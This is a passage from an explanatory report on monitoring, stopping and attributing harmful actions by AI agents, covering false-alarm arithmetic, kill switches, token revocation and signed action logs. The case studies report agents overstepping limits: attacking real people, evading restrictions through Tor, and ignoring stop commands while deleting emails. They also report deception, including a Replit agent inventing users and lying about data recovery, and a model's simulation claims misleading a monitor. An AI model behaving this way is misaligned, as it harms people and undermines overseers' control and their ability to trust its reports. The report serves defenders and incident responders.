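| Agent's record | Export far larger than the request: minutes to a day | Only if the agent skipped or altered a step | Edits unrelated to the task: minutes to a day |
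| Planted record | Fictitious customer in the attachment: seconds | Misses it | Decoy password: whenever a thief tries it |
| Outsiders | Complaints about scam emails: weeks, or never | Supplier asks for its money: weeks | Users or the package repository: an hour to weeks |

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor detects 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That sounds like a good monitor, but each day it raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (1% of 99,990). In general,

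share of alerts that are true = d·h ÷ (d·h + f·(n − h))

where n is the number of actions, h the number of harmful ones, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here the share is 9 ÷ 1,009, or 0.9%. A perfect detection rate would add only one true alert a day. Cutting false alarms to 0.05% leaves the 9 true alerts among about 50 false ones, so that roughly one alert in seven is real.

A second check can have a similar effect. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first monitor (90% and 1%) and makes its errors independently. The operator can then send an alert only when both fire, or when either one does.

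| Monitoring | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share true | Review time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 1% false alarms | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| One check, 0.05% false alarms | 9 | 50 | 15% | 5 hours |
| Two checks, both must fire | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | 1.5 hours |
| Two checks, either may fire | 9.9 | 1,990 | 0.5% | 167 hours |

Requiring both checks saves the work of about ten full-time reviewers but misses nearly one more harmful action a day. This is a good trade for most operators, though perhaps not where a single miss could be catastrophic.

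Making the second check independent of the first is difficult, because two language models that read the same transcript may well make the same mistakes. If the second model wrongly confirms half of the first one's false alarms, 500 remain, and fewer than 2% of alerts are true. Checking the supplier's bank account against earlier payments is a better second check than rereading the transcript, because it uses different evidence.

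Vendors' false positive rates also need to be converted into expected numbers of false alerts. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* claims that its monitor for coding agents catches 93% of high-severity failures, with false positives on under 1% of harmless tool calls. At a rate just below 1%, a company with 100,000 harmless calls a day would get nearly 1,000 false alerts. The chance of a false alert also rises with the length of a run. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is 1%, a harmless run of 100 calls has a 63% chance of at least one false alert (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At a rate of 0.05%, the chance is about 5%.

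After its evaluation incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which the company's model Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents already known and no others of similar or worse severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but finding four known cases again doesn't establish how many unknown ones the search would miss.

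An earlier, narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one incident. An agent had helped select the transcripts, and the selection left out the set of runs containing the incident, which also had internet access. The incident happened in January 2026 but was not discovered until August. By then, an operator that kept its logs for only six months might have deleted the evidence.

### What monitors find in agents' records

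Anthropic also tested an after-the-fact monitor on real harmful actions, using the transcripts of three of its incidents. The monitor was a prompted language model followed by a second filter. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during an attack on a real company that had the same name as the model's fictional target. In the Mythos 5 incident it flagged around 1%, and Anthropic concludes that it would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its environment was a simulation, which misled the monitor.

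When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the flag rate for Mythos 5 rose to about 50%. But seeing the reasoning can also help a monitor. In the third incident, which involved an internal research model, the tool calls and results alone did not trigger a flag, and the monitor raised one only because the model had noticed and described the harm it caused. Operators with the resources should probably run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and review whatever either version flags, accepting the extra false alarms. Three incidents are too few to estimate a detection rate, and Anthropic did the testing itself.

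*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests many more methods on public data. It scores 72 methods, from simple rules to language-model judges, on 1,187 configurations and 1,162 recorded runs. It compares what an auditor can detect from the agent's declared configuration before a run, from the trace so far during the run, and from the finished trace afterwards.

The task before a run was to find permissions that the agent did not need. The score, F1, combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unneeded permissions found, and 1 is perfect. Flagging every permission scores 0.601, and the best language-model judge reached 0.695. In one of the six data sources, a rule that looked only at the order of the permissions scored 1, because the necessary permission was always listed first. Zhao and colleagues reported this flaw in their own data. It is a good reason to distrust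 any detection score whose labels nobody has tested for such shortcuts.

One method predicts whether an agent's run fails, using the run's size and the dependencies between its steps. Its score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. On coding runs, the method scored 0.742 using the first quarter of the trace and 0.804 using the whole trace, so waiting for the complete record helped only modestly.

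Even the early figure is less useful than it looks, because failed runs in that collection were shorter, and a flexible model of run size alone reached 0.794 at the same point. The length of a quarter of a finished run also reveals the length of the whole run, which is information a live monitor would not have. On tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks closer to the support agent's work, no method scored above 0.665, even with the full trace.

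The judges were better at finding the decisive mistake when told that a run had failed. The best of the eleven judges identified the right step in 45% of 126 runs, compared with 12% for random guessing. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which Zhao and colleagues measured separately, did so in between 45% and 50%.

All of these runs are labeled by whether the agent succeeded at its task, not by whether it caused harm. A coding agent that fixed the bug and also copied passwords would count as a success. CatchBench therefore shows how hard traces are to read, but it can't be used to estimate what share of leaks or frauds a monitor would catch.

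### Three days to notice, one hour to stop

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* gives an unusually full account of how harmful actions by AI agents were detected. Seven models attempted a cybersecurity exercise in a total of 122 runs. From 25 July 2026, some of the agents acted against real people and organisations. One proposed malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

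On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The exposure had by then lasted about three days. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. Within an hour of the alert, they had terminated every run and isolated the relevant machines.

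The alarm was raised because the agent used Tor to get around some of the restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. An agent that did not need Tor might have continued for longer. The maintainer had meanwhile challenged and refused the proposal, but was dealing with false identities and had no obvious way of knowing whom to warn. AISI acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

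AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs (8%). Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 separate incidents. The rate differed widely between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining 44 runs had none.

These rates come from deliberately permissive conditions. AISI opened internet access, disabled safeguards, and did not tell the agents to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within its intended scope, although some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. The rates show what these models can do when blocked and loosely supervised.

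AISI then searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. By 1 October it had added real-time monitoring and was able to resume most evaluations, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports.

### What companies report about delay

Figures for ordinary companies come mainly from vendors, which have a commercial interest in the results. The security company Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. They reported taking about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*. If the accounts agent kept running throughout at 40 approvals an hour, it would approve about 280 invoices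 before anyone noticed and a total of about 600 by the end of the response.

The real delays for agents may be much longer. The question covered all insider incidents, and respondents attributed only 28% of them to AI or other autonomous systems. The answers are also estimates, and the average leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed. Although 95% of the companies linked an AI system to at least one incident, that figure does not show how many incidents were serious. Help Net Security separately mentions a serious case in which an agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal without authorisation.

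The survey is more useful on the causes of delay. Sixty-three percent of respondents said they could not see well enough how employees use AI tools. The most common barrier to detection, cited by 46%, was privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring, so buying another monitoring tool will not always help.

According to Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), in an edition distributed by the security vendor Netskope, 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after it has acted. A check one second after the action would count, so the figure does not show that they discover it late.

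### Alerts that nobody acts on

Even a monitor that works perfectly changes nothing if nobody acts on its alerts. Gurucul, another security vendor, reports that 57% of organisations succeed at sorting and scoring insider alerts but only 26% at containing the threat. Missed alerts were also part of the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. It would be unfair to blame missed alerts on laziness, because with 99 false alerts for each true one, a reviewer who closes every alert unread is right 99% of the time.

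Sometimes an alert never reaches a reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use, that turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged ones, and flagged traffic was not sent for review. The case involved contractors chatting with a model rather than agents, but the same mistake is easy to make with an agent's monitor.

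Escalation rules set out in advance who must act on an alert, by when, and what happens if they don't. For the invoice, the rule might be that an alert about a changed bank account on any payment above 10,000 euros goes to the finance employee on call. If she doesn't answer within 30 minutes, it goes to her manager. If nobody has answered after an hour, the payment system holds that one payment until someone decides. This last step matters most when staff have gone home, such as on a Friday evening. Holding the payment is an acceptable default because it is easy to undo. If the rule instead shut down the whole accounts department over a weak signal, somebody would soon disable it.

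Reviewers should first handle alerts about effects that will soon become irreversible. Several weak alerts from the same session should go to the same reviewer together, because each may look harmless alone. Whoever closes an alert should record a reason, and if a reason keeps recurring, the operator should fix the check.

Rules can also allow people to act before they have proof. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the same day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the actual incidents the next day.

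Operators can test the whole process, from monitoring to escalation, with synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of harmful behaviour. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that AI companies report what fraction of these attacks reach human review, what fraction of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. The two fractions multiply, so if monitoring sends 80% of attacks to a person and reviewers escalate 70% of those, only 56% reach someone who can stop the agent. GovAI also criticises a weaker test that OpenAI reported, in which the monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. If employees notice only the obvious cases, a monitor could pass this test and still miss subtle ones.

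The accounts team could run a small version of this test by submitting a dummy invoice with a changed bank account late on a Friday and timing how long someone takes to hold the payment.

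## Stopping the agent and cutting off its access

An agent may keep acting after it is told to stop. In February 2026, OpenClaw started deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although she had asked it only to suggest which ones to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. She typed "do not do that", "stop, don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", according to Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě*, but the deletions continued. She then ran to the computer hosting OpenClaw and killed every process, Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

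### Why a typed request is not a stop mechanism

Yue blames *compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces older text with a summary. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she says her instruction was lost in the process. That would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after three new messages.

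Those messages were more text for the model to read. The software around a model may hold a message until the current tool calls have finished, and the model may then write another deletion call anyway. Any child agents that the first agent has started may never receive the message. Developers can program the software to intercept a fixed command before the model reads it, but few people would remember the exact wording in an emergency.

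An agent can also obey the wrong person. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop mechanism therefore has to verify who is giving the command and rely on controls that the agent cannot alter or bypass.

OpenAI built such a control after an automatic stop failed. In September 2026, one of its research models got around the internet restrictions on its training environment. A reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the replacement, Control Room. Before the model produces any output for a job, the software that runs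 the model checks with Control Room that the job is still authorised. After a stop order, output ends within 35 seconds, whatever the job's own code does. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that even then, the research process may continue without the model. A script the agent has already started could therefore still finish running.

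### The order of steps

Suppose the coding agent has merged the malicious code and is still working. The responder has six things to do.

1. Save the volatile state, which is whatever disappears when the agent's process ends: the text in the model's context, the working memory, the running processes and the open connections.
2. Halt new actions by blocking tool calls at the gateway, and prevent a restart. Many servers automatically restart a program that has died.
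3. Suspend the agent's identity, the account under which it signs in, so that it can't obtain new credentials.
4. Revoke its access tokens, refresh tokens and API keys. Reco's *AI Agent Incident Response Runbook* warns that refresh tokens and cached sessions can survive an incomplete revocation.
5. End child agents, scheduled jobs and queued actions. For the accounts agent, this includes asking the bank about instructions it has already received, because stopping the agent may not cancel them.
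6. Block outbound traffic from the agent's machines, except the connection that carries the logs to safe storage. According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also advises being ready to cut the link between an agent and the infrastructure that runs its model.

Saving the state is the only step that competes with the others for time. Pausing the process often removes the conflict, because a paused process makes no new calls but keeps its memory. AI Investigations (2026), a practitioners' playbook still at version 0.1, recommends revoking credentials at the target service first and suspending the process rather than killing it. Responders can then copy the memory while colleagues carry out steps 3 to 6. Responders should suspend the agent's identity before or when they revoke its tokens, or the agent may sign in again.

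If nobody can pause the agent and the harm is continuing, the responder has to stop the agent before preserving evidence. Copying a running agent's state might take three minutes, during which an agent making 20 calls a minute would make 60 more. That delay is unacceptable while the support agent is sending out customer files, but if the agent has been idle since the leak, the responder can make the copy first. If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the operator may have to revoke its access immediately and ask the vendor to preserve the session.

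Questioning the agent can wait until the copy exists, because the agent may change evidence in response. When Yue later asked OpenClaw whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did, that it had violated the instruction, and that it had already added a new rule to its memory file, which was part of the evidence.

Stopping an agent's child agents requires a list of them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that overseers can interrupt a distributed task only if they reliably track every sub-process and all delegated work. The parent-action field in the action record serves this purpose. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's authority should also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. That would help even if the list were incomplete, provided that the target systems check whether credentials are still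 valid.

Someone also needs the authority to order all this. In the September incident at OpenAI, staff were unsure whether the run should have been stopped. The company's default since then has been to stop the process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. An agent making 20 calls a minute would make 600 in that time, so an operator whose agent moves money or personal data should set a shorter limit.

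### How long revoked access keeps working

An *access token* is a credential that a program presents with each request. A *refresh token* lasts longer, and the program uses it to get new access tokens. Many access tokens are *self-contained*, meaning they carry an expiry time and the issuer's signature, so the target can check them without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but a target that never contacts the issuer will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

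calls after revocation ≤ calls per minute × minutes until the target refuses the token

An agent that makes 20 calls a minute and has 55 minutes left on its access token can make at most 20 × 55 = 1,100 more calls. With five-minute tokens, it can make at most 20 × 5 = 100. Both figures assume that the operator has revoked the refresh token. Otherwise, the agent gets a new access token whenever the old one expires and can keep making calls indefinitely.

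Shorter token lifetimes make agents more dependent on the issuer. An agent with five-minute tokens has to contact the issuer twelve times an hour instead of once, and an outage at the issuer stops every agent within five minutes. Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default. Its *Continuous access evaluation* reports that the company experimented with shorter lifetimes and found that they made services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

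Continuous access checks can cut off an agent before its token expires. In Microsoft's version, an administrator revokes the agent's sessions and the issuer sends a notice to the target, which usually arrives almost immediately but can take up to 15 minutes. At the agent's next call, the target rejects the token and requires a new one. The agent's software requests one from the issuer, which refuses. In another design, *introspection*, the target checks the token's status with the issuer. Checking at every call avoids the delay but adds a lookup to each one. Reusing recent results saves time but brings back a short delay.

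| Method | Longest delay | Further calls at 20 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token with 55 minutes left | 55 minutes | 1,100 |
| Self-contained five-minute token | 5 minutes | 100 |
| Notice pushed to the target | 15 minutes | 300 |
| Status check, answers reused for 35 seconds | 35 seconds | about 12 |
| Status check at every call | none | 0 |

In the worst case, a pushed notice takes longer to cut off access than a five-minute token takes to expire. Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours in sessions with continuous checks, and if a notice failed to arrive, such a token would allow 33,600 calls. Microsoft also warns that changes to access policies and group membership can take up to a day to apply. Removing an agent from a group may therefore have no immediate effect, so an administrator should revoke its sessions explicitly.

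Continuous checks also don't cover every service. Microsoft introduced them first in its email, file and chat services. Until it added them to Azure DevOps, where its customers store and build code, a disabled account could keep its access there for up to an hour (Wong, 2025). Agents often sign in as applications rather than as people. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that an administrator can flag an application's identity as compromised, but this revokes only tokens that carry a particular marker. Blocking new sign-ins requires a separate policy. An operator should find out before an incident which of its agent's targets recheck tokens.

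### Restricting the agent without shutting it down

Full shutdown is not always the best choice. The security vendor Check Point notes in ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* that it also stops useful work halfway, such as a software migration or a customer's request. There are three milder restrictions.

| Restriction | What it stops | What can still go wrong | Cost to the business |
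|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Everything the agent does | Other systems carry out instructions they already have | All of the agent's work, some of it half-finished |
| Read-only mode | Payments, merges, edits and sent messages | The agent reads private data and leaks it through a web request | Staff make every change themselves |
| Human approval for each action | Whatever the approver refuses | The approver agrees to a harmful action | Staff time and delay |
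| Removal of one tool | One kind of action | The agent gets the same effect with another tool | One function |

An agent in read-only mode can still leak data. If it can open web pages, it can put a customer's address into the URL it requests, and the outsider who runs that site will receive it. So read-only mode should come with a block on outbound traffic.

Check Point would shut an agent down at once if an outsider has hijacked it. If the agent is instead pursuing its task too aggressively, which the company considers much more common, it would steer the agent towards a safe alternative. In the company's own laboratory tests, steering stopped attacks about as well as blocking did, and steered agents completed nearly as many tasks as agents with no safeguard. But in the first minutes of a response, nobody knows whether the agent has been hijacked or is pursuing its task too aggressively.

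Starting with a broad restriction and then relaxing it is safer than tightening step by step, which gives a hijacked agent time to use whatever access it still has. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused frontier models in all research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure path for running code fairly quickly, and then decided for each workload whether it could resume.

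In the case of the customer records, the retailer should cut off the support agent completely until it has revoked the agent's tokens. The agent can then draft replies, without the tools for sending email and exporting the database. Staff can check and send the drafts, so customers still get answers, though more slowly.

The accounts agent handles 40 invoices an hour. If a clerk needs three minutes to check each one, approving them all by hand takes two clerks working full time. On a Friday evening, full shutdown is the better choice, since few suppliers will mind being paid on Monday. During the week, human approval makes sense, as long as the clerks see the new bank details next to the previous ones.

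The company must shut down the coding agent completely and freeze the release system, which would otherwise keep publishing the malicious version even after the agent has stopped. Removing only the agent's permission to merge isn't enough if it can still run build scripts, because those scripts may have access to other passwords. Developers can merge urgent changes by hand in the meantime.

Japan AISI warns in its guidance that a company that has not prepared these options may suspend far more than it needs to. Saul recommends drawing up a single decision tree in advance that shows what staff can isolate without breaking production, and the consequences of doing nothing.

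### How containment fails

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Several programs share the agent's credential | Unrelated programs break on revocation, or the account stays active and nobody can tell who is using it | Revoke it anyway, and give each program its own |
| The agent copied or created a credential | A login from an unfamiliar address, or with a key issued during the exposure window | Revoke every key, account and grant that it could read or that dates from the window |
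| Sub-agents continue without their parent | New actions whose parent action belongs to the stopped agent, or continuing charges for model use | End them by their own identities |
| The agent restarts from poisoned memory | The same behaviour returns despite new credentials | Keep it offline until somebody has cleaned the memory |

Shared credentials do most of their harm by delaying revocation. If the accounts agent uses the same key as the payroll system, staff will hesitate to revoke it because that would also cut off payroll, and the agent keeps its access while they decide. Giving each agent a separate identity, as security practitioners recommend in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, lets the operator cut off one agent alone.

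Copied credentials are harder to find. The coding agent may have read a deployment key in a configuration file and saved it in a build job, and suspending the agent's account does not disable that key. The agent may also have exchanged one credential for another before the revocation began. NHI Mgmt Group, an industry group that focuses on software identities, warns that many teams discover such leftover access only after the agent has used it to complete a second task.

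Ending an agent's session leaves its identity in place, including its registration and its trust relationships with other systems. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as a dormant threat. The operator can permanently delete the identity once investigators no longer need it.

Responders also need to deal with the agent's memory during the stop, because other agents may read it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends making shared storage read-only immediately, so that planted text can't spread while responders look for it.

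### Testing that the agent has stopped

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a *stand-down drill*, which separately checks that the agent can no longer reach any system and that it is no longer doing anything.

To check that the agent's access is cut off, a responder uses saved copies of its credentials to send a harmless read request to each target, which should refuse it. The responder then tries to exchange the refresh token for a new access token, which the issuer should also refuse. If a target still accepts the old token, that target remains exposed until the responder blocks the agent there or the token expires.

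Securight's *Incident Response for Agents* suggests checking for activity by looking for open connections, running containers (isolated environments in which programs run) and queued messages. The target systems' logs should contain no new actions under any identity that the agent or its children used, and the model vendor's records should show no further use. Refused attempts also matter. If the firewall blocks a connection from the agent's machine ten minutes after the shutdown, the block works, but something on that machine is still running.

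After stopping the agent, responders should keep watching for new activity until any token they failed to revoke would have expired, and for longer than the longest interval between scheduled runs. If a process had been making 20 calls a minute, five minutes without a call are good evidence that it has stopped, but they don't rule out a job scheduled for two in the morning.

The drill should also take place before any incident and include all the agents that normally work together, because testing one agent alone will not reveal a child agent that keeps running after its parent has stopped. The accounts team could run the drill on a test system with a dummy payment in the queue, and check whether the payment still goes out after everyone believes the agent has stopped.

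## Establishing whether the user, the agent or an outsider was responsible

After stopping the agent, investigators have to find out why it acted. They start with the target system's record of the harm and trace it back to a person.

### From the payment back to a person

The investigation of the fraudulent invoice starts with the payment system's entry, which contains the amount, the fraudster's account number and a reference number. Investigators trace the payment back from that entry in four steps.

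1. Find the credential. The payment system's log should contain an identifier for the token that came with the call.
2. Find the session. The issuer's log shows when it issued that token, to which program, and during whose sign-in.
3. Find the agent. The session leads to one run of the accounts agent and to the action record of that run.
4. Find the principal. The parent action shows what started the run, such as a finance manager's request or a schedule she had set up.

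Each step in tracing an action back to a person needs an identifier that appears in two logs, and many companies can't complete the trace. Nian and colleagues observe that runtime monitors often record the program that carried out an action more reliably than the chain of people and agents behind it. Huang (2026) reports in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that only 28% of organisations that deploy autonomous AI can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor.

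Even a complete chain of authority only partly establishes who was responsible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes who passed authority to whom from where the content came from. A fraudster who hides an instruction in an invoice supplies content but has no authority, so the chain from the payment to the finance manager looks the same with or without him.

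### An agent that appears in the log as its user

Many agents work with a token borrowed from their user. Suppose the accounts agent uses the finance manager's token. The payment system then logs the approval like this, with "sub" standing for subject, the person whose rights the token carries:

```
time:    Friday 18:00:04
action:  approve payment, 48,000 EUR
sub:     finance.manager@company.example
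```

The entry would be identical if the manager had clicked the button herself. In the internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this arrangement *impersonation*, meaning that the agent is "indistinguishable" from the user within the rights that the token grants.

The standard also describes *delegation*, in which the agent keeps an identity of its own. The agent's software sends the token service two tokens, one for the manager and one for the agent. The service checks both and can then issue a new token that contains both identities. If the software sends only the manager's token, delegation is impossible. With a delegated token, and a payment system that logs all of it, the same approval looks like this, with "act" standing for actor:

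```
time:    Friday 18:00:04
action:  approve payment, 48,000 EUR
sub:     finance.manager@company.example
act:     { sub: accounts-agent }
```

Now suppose the accounts agent hands the last step to a sub-agent that does nothing but submit payments. The sub-agent exchanges the token again, and the service nests one actor inside the other:

```
time:    Friday 18:00:04
action:  approve payment, 48,000 EUR
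sub:     finance.manager@company.example
act:     { sub: payment-agent,
           act: { sub: accounts-agent } }
```

The outermost actor in the token is the current one, which made the call, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. Under the standard, the payment system must decide whether to grant access using only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. The token lists earlier actors only for information, but an investigator needs that information.

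A nested delegation chain is only as trustworthy as the services that built it. RFC 8693 does not define how to preserve and check a chain through successive token exchanges, which matters when agents of several companies are involved. The proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026) notes that existing specifications also lack a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token.

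An entry without an actor can safely be attributed to a human only if the agent had no way to use the manager's own session or password. A coding agent that runs on a developer's laptop can often use the developer's session or password, so the entry for its merge may contain only the developer's name, even in a company that issues delegated tokens. A delegated token proves that the agent acted with the manager's rights, but not that she wanted this payment.

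### What each kind of evidence can prove

To separate the four causes, investigators have to combine several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | Whether anyone asked for this effect, or forbade it | Who typed it |
| Approval event and the approver's screen | That someone's account or key agreed to the details displayed | That the person read them, or that they matched the action |
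| Inputs the agent read | Whether an outsider had planted an instruction | That the instruction caused the action |
| Session and device data | Which sign-in, device and network address a message came from | Who was at the keyboard, or what that person meant |
| Tool settings and permissions at the time | Whether a proper call would have had the wrong effect | That the fault was the only cause |

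Investigators can start with the wording of the instruction. If a member of staff wrote "Send the full customer export to this address", the user was largely responsible for the export. An instruction such as "Clear the invoices before the weekend" doesn't settle who was responsible for a payment to an unknown account, because it covers approving invoices in general but hardly a payment of that kind.

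An instruction can also rule out a cause. Huang, relying on Fortune's reporting, describes an investor who built a database with a coding agent from Replit. He had written his key constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, invented 4,000 users to cover the damage, and falsely told him that the data was unrecoverable. If the stored instructions forbade the deletion, nobody could plausibly claim that he had asked for it, but the instructions would not show whether someone had also given the agent too much access.

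Approvals are weaker evidence than they look. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?* that a signature shows that someone used a particular key, but whether that person saw the real action depends on who produced the display. In their reading, none of ten agent runtimes creates an approval record that an outsider can verify. Even if every display is accurate, the user may not have consented to the combined result. Huang imagines a record of 47 approved steps that reveals nothing about what they lead to. A developer who approves "edit installer", "read configuration" and "publish package" one at a time has not necessarily agreed to release code that copies passwords.

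Session data is most useful for disproving an account of what happened. If a finance manager's laptop had been offline since 5:30 p.m., she did not approve an invoice on it at 6:00. She may still have used her phone, or started the agent's run earlier in the day. If the instruction came from her usual laptop during a normal sign-in, that is good evidence that she gave it, but malware or a colleague using her unlocked laptop would leave much the same trace.

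Planted text in the invoice makes an outsider the leading suspect, but the agent may have read the text and ignored it. Investigators need further tests to show that the text affected what the agent did.

Investigators can conclude that the agent acted unprompted only by ruling out other explanations, because no record proves it directly. In the case of the 4,000 customer records, they would have to find that no member of staff asked for the export, that nothing the agent read contained an instruction to send the file, and that the attachment tool worked as intended. If the retailer kept only hashes of the incoming emails, investigators could not read them to check for instructions and would have to record the finding as "undetermined".

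### Records that neither side can deny

In security, *non-repudiation* traditionally means that someone who sent or received a message can't later deny having done so. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) extends the idea from messages and experiments to agents.

Let D be a rule that selects which actions need an entry, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the creation of sub-agents. A system provides *agent non-repudiation* with respect to D if, for every executed action xₖ that D selects, the record L contains an entry eₖ that binds together

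- αₖ, the identity of the agent that took the action,
- (ιₖ, ωₖ), the inputs and outputs observed at the time, and
- the position of xₖ in the order of the session.

If anyone, including the agent or its operator, alters the record after the session, a verification program rejects it and locates the altered entry. So nobody can falsely claim that an action never happened, that the agent received different inputs, or that an approval came before a warning when it came after. When several agents work at once, the record gives only a partial order of events, and each entry also identifies the agent's place in the tree of agents and sub-agents, so moving a sub-agent's action to another parent is detectable too.

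Keita and Homan also require the log to be complete, which hash chains and signatures alone do not ensure. The software must prevent a selected action from taking effect before its log entry exists. Telling the agent to log its own actions does not meet this requirement, because a bug or a dishonest operator could prevent the entry from being written.

Their implementation, K-Veritas, places a recording hook where the agent calls its tools. An outside service signs the record but receives only hashes. The operator never holds the signing key, so it can't alter the log and re-sign it, as a company that signs its own log could. K-Veritas is still vulnerable to an intruder who controls the recording machine or a thief who steals the service's key.

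The definition binds an action to an agent, not to the person behind it. Even a perfect record of this kind would prove that the accounts agent approved 48,000 euros, but not that the finance manager asked it to. If D covers incoming messages, the record establishes what the message contained, but linking the message to her still depends on the sign-in.

This matters because either side may deny responsibility. A user such as the finance manager may say "the agent did it". If the agent used a borrowed token, the payment log can neither confirm nor refute her claim. A delegated token partly supports her because it shows that the agent made the call, but it doesn't show whether she told it to. The best evidence against her would be an instruction signed with a key that only her device holds. Without a signed instruction, investigators have only the transcript and the session data.

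An operator may instead say "the user asked for it". Suppose a travel firm's agent books a flight for 3,000 euros and the traveller denies having requested it. The firm runs the agent, keeps the log and wants the money, so its log is weak evidence on its own. Signing each request doesn't always solve this. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an earlier system by Kodathala, marks each user's message with a tag computed from a secret key that the user and the operator's gateway share. The tag is fast to compute and lets the operator check that the message is genuine, but it can't prove this to a court that distrusts the operator, because the gateway could have produced the same tag itself. A signature made with a private key that only the traveller holds avoids this problem. A simpler precaution is to send the traveller a copy of each request as the agent received it, so that both sides have a record.

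An operator can also deny that its agent was involved. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents of different organisations, addresses this by keeping each agent's signing key in a trusted program, called the kernel, that the agent's own code can't reach. If an entry has a valid signature, anyone who denies the action has to claim that an intruder had taken over the kernel. Outsiders can at least examine that claim by looking at how well the operator protected the key.

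### The AWS outage of December 2025

A public dispute at Amazon shows how two parties can attribute the same event to different causes. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, in mid-December. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also described a second outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, and one senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. The information came from four unnamed people, and Amazon never published its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

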